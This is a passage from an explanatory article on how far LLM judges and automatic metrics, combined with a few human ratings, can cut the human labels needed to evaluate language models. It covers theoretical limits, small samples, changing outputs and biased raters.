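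An example shows why. A model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdict is correct on 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers. Its ten mistakes are then right answers that it rejects, so it rejects 20 answers in total. A rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and only the experts can tell which. The squared correlation is 0.44. In general, if the model's score is *b*, the largest possible saving is

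1 − 1 / (2*b*),

which is 17% for a model that is right 60% of the time and 38% for one that is right 80% of the time. It approaches 50% only as the model's score approaches 100%.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any human ratings. The judge in the earlier kappa example agreed with a person on 80% of answers, but only because both accepted most of them. The correlation between their verdicts is 0.05, so using the judge would save about 0.3% of the ratings.

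Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for various judges on MMLU, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, it was below half even for most models weaker than the judge, and often much smaller on MMLU. The only exception was when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the probability the judge gave to the model's answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the saving, but it was still below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The savings were also below half in every earlier application of the method that Dorner and colleagues reviewed.

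### When the limit does not apply

The limit is looser when judging an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the errors the model makes, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. In *MKA*, the benchmark of professional tasks, the judge disagreed with people on 3.8% of factual checks. For a model that failed 38% of those checks, ε would be 0.1 and the limit would be a factor of 20. The actual saving would be smaller. If the judge's mistakes were equally common in both directions, it would save about 85% of the labels, a factor of 6.5.

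A specialised evaluator trained on many human labels can also be better at judging a task than the model being evaluated is at doing it. Many companies use small, cheap models, which a much stronger model can judge with few errors.

Another option is to divide the inputs into groups, such as school subjects, and sample from each, since a judge that is weaker overall than the model it evaluates may be stronger in some groups. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects of MMLU. Using GPT-4 to judge two stronger models didn't save more than half of the labels in any subject. Using Claude to judge the weaker GPT-4 saved more than half in six subjects.

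### Small samples

The proof that the combined estimate is unbiased assumes a fixed λ, but in practice a developer has to estimate the best λ from the same few ratings. With 20 ratings and a measured correlation of 0.5, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77, so the true saving could be from about 1% to 60%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, with 20 human-rated and 800 unrated outputs. A standard significance test should wrongly favour the first system in 5% of such comparisons. The actual rate was 7% to 9% when the correlation between human and metric differences was 0.3, and 10% to 12% when it was 0.7. A more informative metric made the test less reliable because the result depended more on quantities estimated from 20 ratings.

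For small samples, they propose a permutation test like the one behind SPA, except that it swaps the human and metric scores together and re-estimates λ each time. Its false-positive rate stayed close to 5% in all the simulations. But it assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically, and it detects fewer real differences than the standard test, especially in small samples.

### When the outputs change

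The correction is valid only if the rated outputs are a random sample of the outputs the developer wants to evaluate. In WMT's 2025 test, people rated only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. Combining those ratings with metric scores for all the inputs could bias the estimate, because the metric's average error may differ on the other half.

Corrections can also go out of date. In Schultzberg's earlier example, the judge passes 58.55% of the old version's answers although 63% are good, so the correction is +4.45 points. It passes 58.30% of the new version's answers, and adding the old correction gives 62.75% instead of the true 65%, so the improvement still looks like a loss. To avoid this, people have to rate some of the new version's answers. They also have to rate some answers from any system that a developer has tuned to the metric, because the metric's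 error on other systems may be much smaller.

A different kind of correction uses the judge's error rates. If a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, the true share of good answers is

(share the judge accepts − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

For the old version, this gives the correct 63%. For the new one, it gives 62.7% instead of 65%, because the judge accepts only 87% of that version's good answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and warns that evaluation can become biased or unstable when a judge is more accurate on some outputs than on others. Its method can therefore use different error rates for different groups of outputs. This helps only if the developer knows which groups matter and has enough human labels in each.

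### When the human ratings are biased

Prediction-powered inference corrects the metric towards what the raters would have said, so the combined estimate has the same biases as the raters, such as favouring long answers or missing subtle mistakes. In Popov and colleagues' study, WMT's raters marked only about a fifth of the errors that professional translators found, and adding more metric scores could not make up for the errors the raters overlooked.

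If experts are available for a small part of the rating, the developer can use the same method with crowd workers' ratings as the proxy and experts' ratings as the target. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit then applies to the crowd workers. If the workers' majority vote is right less often than the tested model, crowd labels can replace at most half of the expert labels.

Raters who are merely inconsistent don't bias the estimate, but they reduce the number of ratings a metric can save. If half of the variance in human scores comes from raters' inconsistency, even a metric that perfectly predicted the average rater's score would save only 50% of the ratings. This may be another reason the savings on the translation data were small.

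Differences between groups of raters are a bigger problem when a developer tests models at different times. *EuroExec* (2026), which has human experts evaluate language models on executives' decision tasks, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding new models also becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. If a new group rates only the new model, a difference between the groups can look like a difference between the models. The new raters therefore also need to rate some of the old model's outputs.
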